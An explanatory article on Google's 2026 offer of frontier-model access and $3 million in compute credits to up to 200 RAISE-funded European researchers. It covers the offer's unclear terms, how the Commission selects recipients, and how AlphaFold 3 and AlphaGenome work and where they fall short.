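# Google's offer of AI models and $3 million in compute to 200 European researchers

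## What Google announced in Dublin on 14 October 2026

On 14 October 2026 Google promised up to 200 European researchers direct access to its frontier AI models, along with $3 million in compute credits. Google DeepMind and Google Cloud made the offer. Google DeepMind is the company's AI research laboratory. It began as a London start-up in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. It builds Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models, as well as specialised systems for biology, weather and mathematics. Google Cloud rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet. It lists AI infrastructure, models like Gemini, data management and security tools among its products, and says it has customers in more than 200 countries and territories.

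The European Commission, the EU's executive, will choose the researchers from those it funds under RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe). The Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* describes RAISE as a "virtual European institute" that pools computing power, data, talent and research money from the member states and the private sector.

A frontier model is usually understood as one of the most capable AI models of its time, and most people use the phrase for large general systems that can write, reason and program. News reports of the offer name only specialised scientific systems, so Google seems to be stretching the phrase to include them. A model that predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, cannot write or program. The promise of "frontier models" may therefore not commit Google to offering Gemini.

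Compute is the processing power needed to train or run AI models. Suppliers usually measure it in hours of use of specialised chips. Google designs its own chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and rents them to customers through Google Cloud. A compute credit is a prepaid allowance that the holder can spend only on the giver's cloud services, at the giver's prices. The $3 million is therefore a gift of services rather than money, and a laboratory cannot use it to pay a doctoral student, buy a server or rent chips from a competitor.

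Google has offered European researchers both computing resources and funding before. Google's *New support for AI advancement in Central and Eastern Europe* says that INSAIT, a computer science institute in Sofia, would receive over $1 million in cloud resources, including Tensor Processing Units, and another $1 million for eight doctoral scholarships. Reports of the 2026 offer mention model access and credits, but no cash.

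### The wording of the offer

News reports differ on whether 200 is the maximum number of researchers. Reuters reported in *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud to allow European researchers access to frontier models* (2026) that the two businesses "will provide" access to "up to 200" researchers. AFP, the French agency, wrote of 200 researchers without "up to", both in Folha de S.Paulo's *Google diz que liberará a grupo de pesquisadores o acesso a modelos* (2026) and in News.gr's *Η Google θα δώσει πρόσβαση σε 200 Eυρωπαίους ερευνητές* (2026). "Up to" is also missing from the headline of Tech.eu's *Google to provide 200 European scientists access to its frontier models* (2026) and from the report by the Austrian agency APA, *Google stellt seine KI europäischen Forschern zur Verfügung* (2026). Reuters' version is safer to rely on because it commits Google to less. If it is right, Google could start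 with a group of forty without breaking a promise.

On the day of the announcement, the Commission still had to pick the researchers, so the offer was a promise. Some headlines didn't reflect this, most clearly The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reads as if the gift were complete, although the article keeps the wording "up to 200". APA's headline also puts the offer in the present tense, and only the article's first sentence makes clear that Google intends to do this in the future.

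Reuters and APA both name five tools:

- AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and of the molecules that attach to them
- AlphaGenome, which takes a stretch of DNA and predicts what a change in it would do
- WeatherNext, which produces weather forecasts
- AlphaEarth Foundations, which condenses satellite observations into a uniform description of the Earth's surface
- AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms by writing and testing programs

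The list may not be complete, because Reuters introduces it with "including" and APA with the German for "such as". Google DeepMind's *Science* page shows other systems that would suit a research programme, among them AlphaMissense, a catalogue of genetic mutations that helps trace the causes of disease; AlphaProteo, which designs new proteins; and AlphaProof, which works on mathematical problems in a formal language. Google may include these, but nothing in the published wording gives researchers reason to expect it.

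In the statement that APA quotes, Google says that giving research teams direct access to computing capacity and up-to-date tools should speed up European innovation and make the continent's science more competitive. Reuters adds the more concrete claim that the tools will help researchers tackle complex problems faster, such as predicting extreme weather and mapping molecular structures. Neither agency reports a measurable target, such as a number of projects or papers.

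Before the Dublin announcement, Google DeepMind already had a programme giving all 17 of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories early access to its science tools. Google Cloud (2026) had also committed $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits to researchers working on the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme to speed up science with AI. In its article on the European offer, Folha de S.Paulo noted that specialists had been complaining that access was restricted to researchers in the United States. The newspaper did not identify the specialists or the models they meant, so the complaint may concern other companies' systems more than Google's.

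### Three meetings in Dublin

In the second half of 2026, Ireland holds the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet. Dublin therefore hosted several AI meetings within a month, and it is easy to link Google's offer to the wrong one.

Google timed its announcement to the International AI Summit of 14 October. Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment organised the summit at the RDS, a Dublin events venue, under the theme "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness". According to *International AI Summit*, by the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU, the programme covered using AI in particular industries, building European AI capacity and the opportunities ahead. The summit also opened European AI Innovation Month, a series of events that ran until 17 November. Google's statement about the competitiveness of European science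 fitted the theme, though the organisers meant the competitiveness of Europe's economy.

AFP's report of the offer was on News.gr by 7:11 Dublin time (9:11 in Athens), nearly two hours before the summit was due to start at 9:00, so Google had evidently briefed the press beforehand. At the summit, a co-founder of Google DeepMind called recent AI incidents "early warning shots", according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU commissioner for start-ups, research and innovation, gave a keynote speech there and met separately with Google DeepMind during her visit. The Brussels Times' *EU’s AI talent grows quickly as Ireland climbs start-up rankings* (2026) reported the meeting but did not say what they discussed.

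The next day, 15 October, the Commission launched the RAISE pledge scheme at the European AI in Science Summit, also in Dublin (press release IP/26/2175, cited in CDE Universitat de València, 2026). Under the scheme, companies and foundations promise resources to researchers. They can pledge AI models, computing capacity, software licences, data, training, fellowships or money. They must also show sustained support for AI in science beyond their direct commercial interests.

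The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists seven initial contributors: the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the chip designer Nvidia, the scientific publishers Elsevier and Frontiers, the drug company Sanofi, the French AI company Mistral, and Google DeepMind. The article does not describe what Google DeepMind pledged. The pledge is very probably the offer announced in Dublin, since both run through RAISE and the offer came a day earlier, but the article does not equate them. Google Cloud, which sells the computing time that the credits buy, is not on the list.

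A month later, on 13 November, the leaders of the 27 EU countries met in Dublin for their first summit on AI, which could be confused with the October events because it was called the "first AI summit". It was called by António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings as president of the European Council. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), published that morning, described an agenda of funding, red tape and guardrails, with briefings from Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The agenda it described did not include Google's offer. The debate took place, according to that afternoon's Euronews headline, *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026). About 50 leaders from across the continent had also met in Dublin the day before as the European Political Community, a wider forum than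 the EU, so "Dublin summit" in news reports from those weeks may refer to that meeting instead.

### Terms that Google has not made public

Reuters, AFP and APA did not report most of the practical details a researcher would need to decide whether the offer is worth planning around.

They contain no start date, closing date or length of access. Prepaid cloud allowances commonly expire, and research projects often run for several years. A group that builds its methods around a tool could lose access after twelve months, or have to start paying list prices, before its grant ends.

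It is also unknown how the credits will be divided. The News International calls the $3 million a "shared pool", a phrase that appears in none of the agency reports and may be the newspaper's own. An even split among 200 people would give each $15,000, but the published wording doesn't require one, and researchers' needs vary widely. A biologist who wants a few hundred structure predictions uses far less computing time than a team that trains its own model. There could be a limit per person, a limit per project, or no limit other than the total.

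It is also unclear from the reports whether researchers must spend the credits to use the five tools. According to Reuters, researchers get model access "together with" the credits. This could mean that the tools are free to use and the $3 million is extra. It could equally mean that every run of a tool on Google's machines uses up credits, so the whole gift is capped at $3 million. The offer is much more generous under the first reading.

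AFP and APA write that the offer includes Google's most advanced AI models. Most readers would take that to include general-purpose models such as Gemini, but the agencies name only scientific tools. One of Google's scientific tools, AlphaEvolve, uses Gemini models to write its programs, so anyone with AlphaEvolve would be using Gemini indirectly. The American commitment is more explicit, since it includes AI tokens, the small pieces of text by which suppliers meter the use of language models. No report of the European offer mentions tokens. But Google Cloud sells access to Gemini, so recipients could presumably spend some of their credits on it unless Google restricts what the credits can buy.

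It is also unclear what "direct access" means technically. Google could provide a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that researchers could run it on their own computers and keep their data there. Or it could provide an API, an interface through which a researcher's program sends requests to a model on Google's servers. With an API, researchers would have to send their data to Google, which could update or withdraw the model. A hospital group working with patients' genomes would need to know which kind of access it was getting before it applied.

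The agencies also do not say who would own a discovery, whether recipients may publish freely or use their findings commercially, whether they must credit Google, or whether the company may look at and learn from what they submit. Such terms could decide whether a university's lawyers let a researcher accept the offer. Conditions may well exist in documents that Google or the Commission has yet to publish, so their absence from a few short news reports is weak evidence that the offer is unconditional.

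None of these October reports names a recipient. The Commission will review the pledge scheme every year, and The Brussels Times reports that pledges and progress are due to be presented at future European AI in Science Summits. If Google DeepMind's pledge is this offer, the number of researchers who have received access should be reported there.

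## How the Commission chooses the researchers

Research groups would first win RAISE grants, then the Commission would choose up to 200 people from the groups it funds, and Google would give them access to its systems. The Commission has published detailed rules for the grants, but the October news reports contain no criteria for choosing the 200, timetable or appeal process. According to APA, the statement that the Commission will choose the researchers comes from Google. It is also unclear whether researchers will apply for access or the Commission will nominate them.

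### RAISE and its critics

The Commission proposed RAISE in October 2025, in *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), and launched it as a pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025), a notice on the EU's portal for mobile researchers, compares the planned institute to a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The comparison is loose because RAISE links existing laboratories and computing centres, whereas CERN has its own site and machines. During the pilot, a "RAISE researcher" is in practice someone whose work is funded by a RAISE grant.

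The grants are small by EU standards. Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* puts the core of RAISE at €107 million in calls for proposals, about 0.11% of the €93.5 billion for Horizon Europe, the EU's main research funding programme. The Commission has separately promised €600 million to give researchers time on AI gigafactories, the very large publicly supported data centres that the EU plans to build.

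Anna Kreshuk, who leads a machine-learning group at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, was among those who criticised the plan's speed and flexibility in Science|Business. Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the Commission's research department, made the Commission's case for it, telling a conference that RAISE would bring large-scale AI to "a biologist in Copenhagen, a climate scientist in Warsaw" and a humanities scholar in Rome. Russo also argued that the United States and China, though strong in AI, had no strategy for AI in science. That is out of date for the United States, whose government set up the Genesis Mission in November 2025.

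The European Commission responds more directly to the criticism about flexibility. It says it will build RAISE in phases, so that the institute can grow as its partners and their needs change, and develop it further under the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. This answers the criticism only partly, because each phase still runs through calls whose topics and budgets officials write long in advance. The topics for 2027 were already in the programme when the pilot began. The dates also support the criticism about speed, since the largest call of the pilot closed more than a year after the launch in Copenhagen.

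Companies could in principle provide gifts faster, because they can open an account for a researcher in days. Google's offer loses much of that speed because recipients must already have RAISE funding. A biologist with a good project but no RAISE grant has to wait for a suitable call, win a grant and then be selected by the Commission.

RAISE also has shared services that are open more widely. *RAISE Hub* (2026), from EGI, a federation of computing centres that serve European science, announces a website where researchers can look for collaborators, data, computing power and expertise. The website launched on 15 October 2026. RAISE's own site has an Observatory, grouped with its resources, and a Forum for discussion and consultation, which is tied to a set of working groups. According to RAISE's *Open Science & Trustworthy AI*, one of these groups deals with data protection, intellectual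 property and the reproducibility of research, and aims to agree on common principles. Those are the subjects on which Google's terms matter most to a university, but the page lists no role for the group in selecting researchers or negotiating with donors.

### The six grant calls

In October 2025 the Commission presented five calls as a €100 million package, but their budgets add up to €89.8 million. A sixth call, "Science for AI", is in a different part of Horizon Europe. The grant-listing site DevelopmentAid, which published *Horizon Europe (2021 - 2027)*, lists its budget as €17 million. Adding this call brings the total to €106.8 million, which is consistent with the €107 million that Science|Business reports.

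| Call | Budget | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Network of laboratories in materials science | €15 million | Closed 21 April 2026 |
| Network in agriculture and environmental pollution | €12.8 million | Closed 21 April 2026 |
| Science for AI | €17 million | 2026 call |
| Doctoral networks in any discipline | €30 million | Closed 24 November 2026 |
| Automated laboratories, initially in materials science | €29 million | 2027 call |
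| Automated laboratories in food research | €3 million | 2027 call |

RAISE has two thematic networks, each with enough budget for one consortium, a group of institutions that applies together. At least half the members must have a record of developing AI for research, according to the call text on CORDIS, the Commission's database of research funding. The consortium must agree on the main problems of its field, work on them together, and share data and models with the rest of RAISE. According to *AI in Science RAISE 2026*, a presentation for applicants, the Commission wants experts in materials science to lead the materials network, not AI specialists from computer science.

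"Science for AI" is meant for research on AI itself. Applicants must be AI research institutes or larger research organisations with a dedicated AI branch. The calls for 2027 will pay for laboratories in which software plans experiments, runs them on robotic equipment and uses the results to decide what to try next. The materials call has room for about three such projects and the food call for one.

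The procedure for doctoral networks is less direct. Applicants submit their proposal to the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, the EU's established scheme for training researchers, and ask for RAISE to consider it too. Experts score it like any other proposal in that scheme. The Commission then takes the best RAISE candidates from the reserve list of good proposals that the ordinary budget could not cover. It stops when their combined requests reach about three times the €30 million available, so about €90 million worth of proposals should reach the last round. In that round, another group of experts judges how well each proposal fits the theme of AI in science, and the final ranking combines this judgement with the original score.

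Fit with AI in science is a demanding criterion. CORDIS's *RAISE Doctoral Networks for AI in Science (RAISE pilot)* requires doctoral candidates to develop new AI systems or play a significant part in developing them, so only using someone else's software is not enough. Google's offer matches this requirement poorly because it consists largely of finished tools. A student who planned only to run protein structures through AlphaFold 3 would have a weak case for a RAISE doctorate. Those who met the requirement might have more use for the compute credits than for the models.

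### Who has won, and when

The European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA) runs the two network calls for the Commission. Its *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science* (2025) lists both calls as closed and names no winners. Under Horizon Europe's rules, the Commission normally has to tell applicants the result within five months of a deadline and sign the grants within eight, which for the networks means by about 21 September and 21 December 2026. When Google made its offer, the winners had therefore probably been told, but some or all of them may still have been waiting for a contract.

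Doctoral researchers will be available much later. Digital AI Finance's *RAISE Doctoral Networks for AI in Science*, an unofficial guide for applicants, gives the application deadline as 24 November 2026, almost six weeks after the announcement in Dublin. On the usual schedule, applicants will hear the results in late April 2027 and sign grant agreements by late July. Most networks can hire their students only after signing. If the Commission chose the 200 researchers before the end of 2026, it could not include any RAISE doctoral candidates or anyone from the automated laboratories.

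This makes the missing timetable important. A quick selection would favour senior people in a few established laboratories, since they are the ones who win network grants. A selection spread over two or three years could include students, who often do the computing, but the tools on Google's list might be out of date by the time the students could use them.

### How many people could qualify

The published rules do not include the number of RAISE researchers, but the budgets allow a rough estimate. The two networks and the "Science for AI" project have €44.8 million between them. If a researcher costs €100,000 a year including overheads and a project lasts four years, that money could support about 112 full-time posts.

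The doctoral budget is easier to convert into posts. Digital AI Finance gives a maximum of about €8,420 a month per candidate, covering salary, allowances and a payment to the institution. At that rate, €30 million pays for about 99 students for three years, or 74 for four. The automated laboratories might add another 80 posts, but probably fewer, because some of their money will go on equipment. The whole pilot would then support somewhat fewer than 300 full-time posts, and the 2026 networks alone would support fewer than Google's 200.

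There will be more people than posts, perhaps several times more, because professors commonly spend only part of their week on any one project. Even so, 200 places seems like a lot for a programme of this size. If the Commission chooses only from people on RAISE grants, it may accept a large share of those who are interested, and the main hurdle will have been getting the grant.

The Commission could also read "funded by RAISE" more broadly. Each of the two networks may pass on up to 15% of its budget to outside groups, in grants of no more than €60,000. That is enough for about 69 grants of the full amount, or more smaller ones. The groups receiving them would be partly funded by RAISE without belonging to a RAISE consortium. According to the "Science for AI" call on CORDIS, projects under the EIC Pathfinder, an EU scheme for early-stage technology, are also due to become part of RAISE.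 If their researchers counted, the pool would grow considerably, and the Commission would need criteria for choosing from it.

### Whether British and Swiss researchers count

Google promised access to European researchers, but the countries in Horizon Europe are not exactly the same as those in Europe. Countries outside the EU can become "associated" by paying into the programme, and their institutions can then win grants on much the same terms as those in member states. The United Kingdom has been associated since the beginning of 2024. Switzerland signed its agreement in November 2025, effective from the start of that year.

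The rules of RAISE treat associated countries like EU members. A doctoral network needs at least three independent organisations from three different EU or associated countries, and the outside groups that receive small grants from the thematic networks may be in either. British institutions do win this kind of funding. CORDIS's *Secure AI and Digital Twin Empowered Smart Internet-of-Energy* (2025) describes a British-coordinated doctoral network on managing energy systems. The network is funded through the same Marie Skłodowska-Curie scheme that RAISE will use to fund its students, though it is not a RAISE project.

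A researcher in Manchester or Zurich who works on a RAISE grant therefore seems to meet Google's one stated condition. The Commission could still settle the matter with an explicit rule, such as one restricting the 200 places to the EU. Canada, New Zealand and South Korea are associated with the part of Horizon Europe that pays for the thematic networks, so a chemist in Toronto could be a RAISE researcher without being European in the ordinary sense. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie scheme also accepts doctoral candidates of any nationality, and it would be odd to exclude a Brazilian student in Lyon from an offer meant to help science in Europe.

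The rules are stricter for organisations established in China, which cannot take part in the "AI in science" calls at all. The Commission excluded them when it wrote the calls, so the exclusion will automatically apply to Google's offer.

### The pledge scheme

The idea of asking companies for help dates from the start of RAISE. *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025), the European Union's two-page summary of its strategy, lists a "pledge campaign with key AI stakeholders" among the planned actions. A year later, the Commission launched a scheme in Dublin that addresses what it calls enablers of AI in science, according to a Spanish summary posted by CDE Universitat de València. The Brussels Times says the scheme is meant to add in-kind contributions, which are goods or services given instead of money, to public research funding. Other organisations can still join.

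The permitted gifts include AI models and computing capacity, the two things Google promised. This makes it more likely that the offer is Google DeepMind's pledge. The pledge could still include more than the offer, such as training, or it could be in Google DeepMind's name because the Commission listed only one part of the company.

Pledgers' support must be sustained and go beyond "direct commercial interests". The word "direct" matters because a rule against every commercial benefit would have excluded nearly all of the first seven pledgers. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to research computing centres, and Sanofi would profit from advances in biology. The Novo Nordisk Foundation is a charitable foundation, but it controls the drug company of the same name.

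Google's credits come close to breaching the condition. They cost the company less than their list price if researchers use them on machines that would otherwise stand idle, and a laboratory that has set up its data and programs on Google Cloud is more likely to become a paying customer. But Google charges nothing for the credits, and many of the likely recipients work in fields where academic budgets are too small to interest a large cloud business. The offer probably meets the condition as long as recipients remain free to leave Google Cloud. A requirement to buy further services or to use only Google's products would be hard to reconcile with the condition.

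"Sustained" may be the harder word to satisfy. A single $3 million allowance that researchers use up in a year is a donation, and a company would have to renew or add to it before anyone could reasonably call the support sustained. The Commission can ask about this at the yearly review. To be useful, the review would have to count the people who got access and the credits they used, because a company can truthfully report that it made $3 million available even if researchers used a tenth of it.

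### How independent of Google the choice is

Google says the Commission will select the researchers, which addresses the suspicion that a company might give its products to academics who are likely to praise them. The grant competitions protect against this fairly well, because outside experts score the proposals against criteria that the Commission published before the offer existed. The deadline for the thematic networks passed almost six months before the announcement in Dublin, so nobody could have written a network proposal with Google's offer in mind. Doctoral applicants had a few weeks in which they could have added a reference to it.

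Protection is weaker when the Commission chooses which grant holders become users, because it has discretion and no published criteria bind it. The Commission wants more companies to make pledges and will want successes to show at future summits, which gives it some reason to prefer projects that make good use of a donor's tools and to avoid embarrassing the donor. Zaharieva's meeting with Google DeepMind during the Dublin visit is weak evidence of anything improper. The Commission announced the meeting, and The Brussels Times lists meetings on the same trip with three other companies, none of them among the first to pledge: the translation firm DeepL, the Irish biotechnology company Nuritas and the chip maker Analog Devices.

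Google's main influence is its choice of tools, which determines which researchers have a reason to accept the offer. The tools fit the RAISE calls unevenly. AlphaEarth Foundations and WeatherNext could clearly help the network on agriculture and pollution, and AlphaEvolve could help anyone who needs a better algorithm. But the other thematic network works on materials, and none of the five tools is specifically for designing batteries or solar cells. AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome would be most useful in biology and medicine, which have no thematic network in the pilot. Researchers in those fields will have to enter mainly through the doctoral networks, which take all disciplines, or through food research, where work on proteins and fermentation begins with the 2027 call.

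The Commission can therefore pick whomever it likes, but many of those researchers may have little use for what Google offers. It could correct this by persuading Google to add tools or by giving materials scientists a larger share of the credits, though it is unknown whether it has the right to divide them. If Google sets a fixed allowance for each person, the Commission only chooses who receives it.

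Google also controls the last step, since a researcher whom the Commission has chosen will presumably need a Google account and have to accept the company's terms of use. Cloud companies routinely refuse customers who are subject to sanctions or whose planned use breaks their policies. This would be a formality for most materials scientists, but it could matter to someone studying dangerous viruses, whose work Google may consider too risky to support even if the Commission has approved it for funding. An agreement between the Commission and Google could limit refusals to stated grounds and stop Google from asking researchers to describe unpublished work before it grants access.

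Researchers whom the Commission does not select would have few remedies. Applicants for Horizon Europe grants can request a review if they believe their proposal's evaluation was procedurally flawed, but that right does not extend to access to a company's software. Rejected researchers could complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions but whose recommendations are not binding. The Ombudsman has no authority over Google, so a researcher whom the Commission selected but Google turned away would have to complain to the company.

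## AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome, the two biology models

Two of the five tools on Google's list, AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome, are for molecular biology, and they cover different stages of how a cell makes a protein. The cell copies a gene from DNA into RNA, cuts pieces out of the RNA, joins the rest, and uses the result as instructions for building a chain of amino acids. The chain folds into a protein, whose shape largely determines what it can do. AlphaGenome covers the stages up to the finished RNA, and researchers mostly use AlphaFold 3 for the protein.

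### How AlphaFold 3 works

Google DeepMind built AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that uses AI to discover drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a single network that predicts structures involving nearly every type of molecule in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures. Earlier programs mostly specialised in one type of pairing, such as proteins with RNA.

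The user lists the molecules that might fit together. They enter a protein, DNA or RNA as its sequence of letters, and a small molecule, such as a drug, as a line of text that shows which atoms are bonded to which. Aspirin, for example, is CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O. The user can also add ions and chemical modifications, but doesn't have to know anything about the shape of the result.

The model splits this input into units called tokens, one for each amino acid, each DNA or RNA letter, and each atom of a small molecule. It also uses related protein and RNA sequences from other organisms. If two positions in a protein tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded structure.

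The network then builds a table with a row and a column for every token. Each cell contains 128 numbers that describe the relation between two tokens. A protein of 400 amino acids with a drug of 30 atoms has 430 tokens, so its table has 184,900 cells. A part of the network called the pairformer revises the table 48 times. When it updates the cell for tokens A and B, it also uses the cells that link each of them to a third token, C. This helps because the distances between the three tokens have to form a possible triangle. If A and B are both close to C, they can't be far from each other.

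The model uses the table to generate atom positions through diffusion, a technique that many image generators also use. During training, the developers randomly displaced the atoms of known structures and trained the network to recover the original positions. The network learned local chemistry, such as bond lengths, from small displacements and the overall arrangement of atoms from large ones. To make a prediction, the model starts with atoms in random positions and corrects them step by step, using the table as a guide.

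AlphaFold 3 can predict different structures from different random starting numbers, called seeds. In most of their tests, Abramson and colleagues used five seeds, generated five structures from each, and kept whichever of the 25 had the best confidence score.

AlphaFold 3 gives several such scores. The pLDDT score runs from 0 to 100 for each atom and estimates how well its surroundings match the real structure. For each pair of tokens, the predicted aligned error estimates how far out of place one would be if the predicted and real structures were lined up on the other. A protein with two rigid halves can have low errors within each half and high errors between them, which means the halves are probably right but their arrangement is uncertain. The ipTM score rates the contact between two molecules from 0 to 1.

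In the paper's tests, predictions with higher confidence were generally more accurate. But these scores only concern positions, so a high ipTM doesn't indicate how tightly a drug binds or whether it would affect the protein.

### How accurate AlphaFold 3 is

Abramson and colleagues tested the model's predictions for small molecules on PoseBusters, a set of 428 protein structures, each with a small molecule bound to it. A prediction counted as correct if it placed the small molecule within about 2 ångströms of its measured position, a little more than the length of a typical chemical bond. For this test, they trained a separate version of the model on data up to September 2019, so that it wouldn't have seen the test structures. That version got about three-quarters of them right, compared with roughly half for Vina, a standard program for fitting small molecules into proteins. Vina also had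 information from the solved structure, which a researcher working on a new protein wouldn't have.

AlphaFold 3 also beat specialised systems at predicting how proteins bind to DNA and RNA, and it improved on its predecessor for contacts between proteins. It did less well on RNA alone. On ten RNA structures from a 2022 prediction contest, it beat the best AI entry but did worse than an entry that had help from human experts. It correctly placed fewer than half of the sugars attached to proteins in a test that included measured structures of all qualities.

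Those results are from 2024, and the PoseBusters test has a weakness. Removing the test structures from the training data leaves similar structures in, so a model can score well by reproducing where a similar molecule sat in a similar protein. This is little help with a drug target unlike those in the training data.

In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025), Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on about 2,600 structures released after the training data ended. The models did well on structures that resembled earlier ones and much worse on the rest. In the same year, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill altered an enzyme so that it should no longer have been able to hold its usual partner molecule, but AlphaFold 3 and its competitors often still put the molecule in the old place. At least in these cases, the models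 seem to rely more on recognising patterns than on the physics of binding.

Newer models have also caught up with AlphaFold 3 or passed it. Boltz-2, released in June 2025 by researchers at MIT and the company Recursion, estimates how strongly a small molecule binds as well as where. Its structures are roughly comparable with AlphaFold 3's for many types of molecule, though weaker for antibodies. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs reported that its own unreleased system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on hard, unfamiliar cases. AlphaFold 3 is still a very useful tool, but calling it "frontier" is generous, because it was no longer the most capable model of its kind when Google offered it to European researchers, even among models from companies owned by Google's parent.

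### Where AlphaFold 3 goes wrong

Many proteins have stretches with no fixed shape. AlphaFold 3 is a diffusion model, which produces sharply defined atoms everywhere, so it can produce a false fold for such a stretch. To reduce this problem, Abramson and colleagues added predictions from an older version of AlphaFold to the training data. The older version represents shapeless regions as long, loose loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same. False folds still occur, but they usually have very low confidence scores, so a user who checks the scores will catch most of them. Someone who looks only at the picture may not.

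The model also sometimes gets the handedness of molecules wrong. Many molecules have two forms that are mirror images, like left and right gloves, and a protein may bind only one of them. In the PoseBusters test, 4.4% of predictions had the wrong handedness, even though the input specified the correct form and the developers penalised such errors when choosing among the 25 candidates. Some predictions also contain overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. In the worst cases, entire protein chains overlap. Software can detect both kinds of error, so researchers who check for them can discard the affected structures.

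Protein movement is harder to model. Proteins often change shape as they work, but AlphaFold 3 was trained on still structures and normally predicts only one. The paper's example is cereblon, a protein that certain cancer drugs bind to. Cereblon is open when empty, and researchers have seen it closed only with a drug attached, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases. Running the model repeatedly with different seeds doesn't solve this, because the resulting structures don't represent the range of shapes the protein takes in solution.

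Repeated runs do help with antibodies, the immune proteins that recognise viruses and other targets. The developers found that accuracy kept improving up to 1,000 seeds, 200 times as many as they normally used. Two groups with the same allowance of computing time could therefore predict very different numbers of structures with AlphaFold 3, depending on the proteins they study.

### How AlphaGenome works

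About 2% of human DNA codes for proteins. Some of the other 98%, called non-coding DNA, controls when and where genes are active. Control regions called promoters lie next to genes, where copying into RNA starts. Others, called enhancers, can be hundreds of thousands of letters away and reach the gene because DNA folds back on itself. A change in non-coding DNA can also disrupt splicing, the cutting and joining of RNA. Such changes are hard to interpret because, unlike changes in protein-coding DNA, they have no simple code for reading off their effects.

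*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes a stretch of 1,048,576 DNA letters and predicts what laboratory instruments would measure along it. The first part of the network detects short patterns and compresses the sequence, the middle part relates distant positions to each other, and the final part restores the detail.

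For human DNA, the model outputs 5,930 tracks. Each track predicts the measurements that one type of experiment would produce along the sequence in one tissue or cell type. Some tracks predict how much RNA the cell makes from each position, and others predict where the cell cuts the RNA, how accessible the DNA is, or which proteins attach to it. Many tracks have a separate value for every letter. The model also predicts which distant parts of the sequence touch each other, but only in blocks of 2,048 letters.

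To score a mutation, the software runs the model on the normal sequence, then again on the same sequence with the mutation, and compares the tracks. For the activity of a gene, the score is the natural logarithm of a ratio:

score = ln(predicted RNA with the mutation ÷ predicted RNA without it)

A score of 0 means no change, and −0.69 means the amount of RNA halves. In one of the paper's examples, a single-letter change near the gene APOL4 scored −1.52, so the model predicted about a fifth of the normal amount. Measurements from human colon tissue confirmed that people with this change make less of the RNA. For splicing, the software uses the largest difference at any cutting site. A comparison takes less than a second on a high-end chip, so a laboratory can test thousands of mutations in an afternoon.

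AlphaGenome's developers first trained a group of models on measurements from published experiments on human and mouse cells. They then trained a single "student" model to reproduce the group's predictions on sequences with random mutations, and this training made it faster and more reliable at scoring DNA changes.

### How accurate AlphaGenome is

The developers compared AlphaGenome with the best outside model for each of 26 tests of predicting the effects of mutations, and AlphaGenome did as well or better on 25. On the other, which used laboratory measurements of splicing, a specialised model called Pangolin did slightly better.

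This impressive record only ranks AlphaGenome against other models, some of which were not very accurate. One test measured how well models predict whether mutations known to change a gene's activity raise or lower it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, AlphaGenome scored 0.80 and the previous best model 0.75. The size of the effect is harder to predict. Across 17,675 known effects, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.50 when direction was included, but only 0.10 for size alone. Researchers can therefore put some trust in a prediction that a gene becomes less active, but much less in a prediction that its activity falls by 40% rather than 20%.

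AlphaGenome is more useful when unclear cases are excluded. Avsec and colleagues set a threshold at which its predictions of direction were 90% accurate. At that threshold, its predictions covered 41% of the known mutations, compared with 19% for the previous best model.

The developers acknowledge that the model has trouble with control regions more than 100,000 letters from the gene, and that it underestimates the effects of very distant enhancers. The million-letter window is long enough for almost all control regions, since 465 of the 471 enhancers that experiments have linked to a gene are within that distance.

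An outside preprint, *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026), measured how large this error can be. It compared AlphaGenome's scores for 20,549 single-letter changes in 15 control regions with existing laboratory results. Close to genes, the typical spread of the scores was 2.3 times as wide as that of the laboratory results, but in regions at least 10,000 letters away it was only about a tenth as wide. A score of 0.1 is therefore ordinary near a gene but extreme at a distant enhancer. Ranking all the changes together by raw score was barely better than chance.

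Fifteen regions is a small sample, and the laboratories had measured most of the effects outside the DNA's natural surroundings, which may explain part of the mismatch. Still, the result fits the weakness the developers describe and is a good reason to compare AlphaGenome's scores only within the same region, where they were moderately informative in many cases, according to the preprint.

*Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* also reported discouraging results for AlphaGenome. The model predicted a significant change for 62% of the genetic variants that altered an enhancer's activity in the laboratory, but also for 47% of those that didn't. Its predictions of RNA levels barely correlated with the measured effects.

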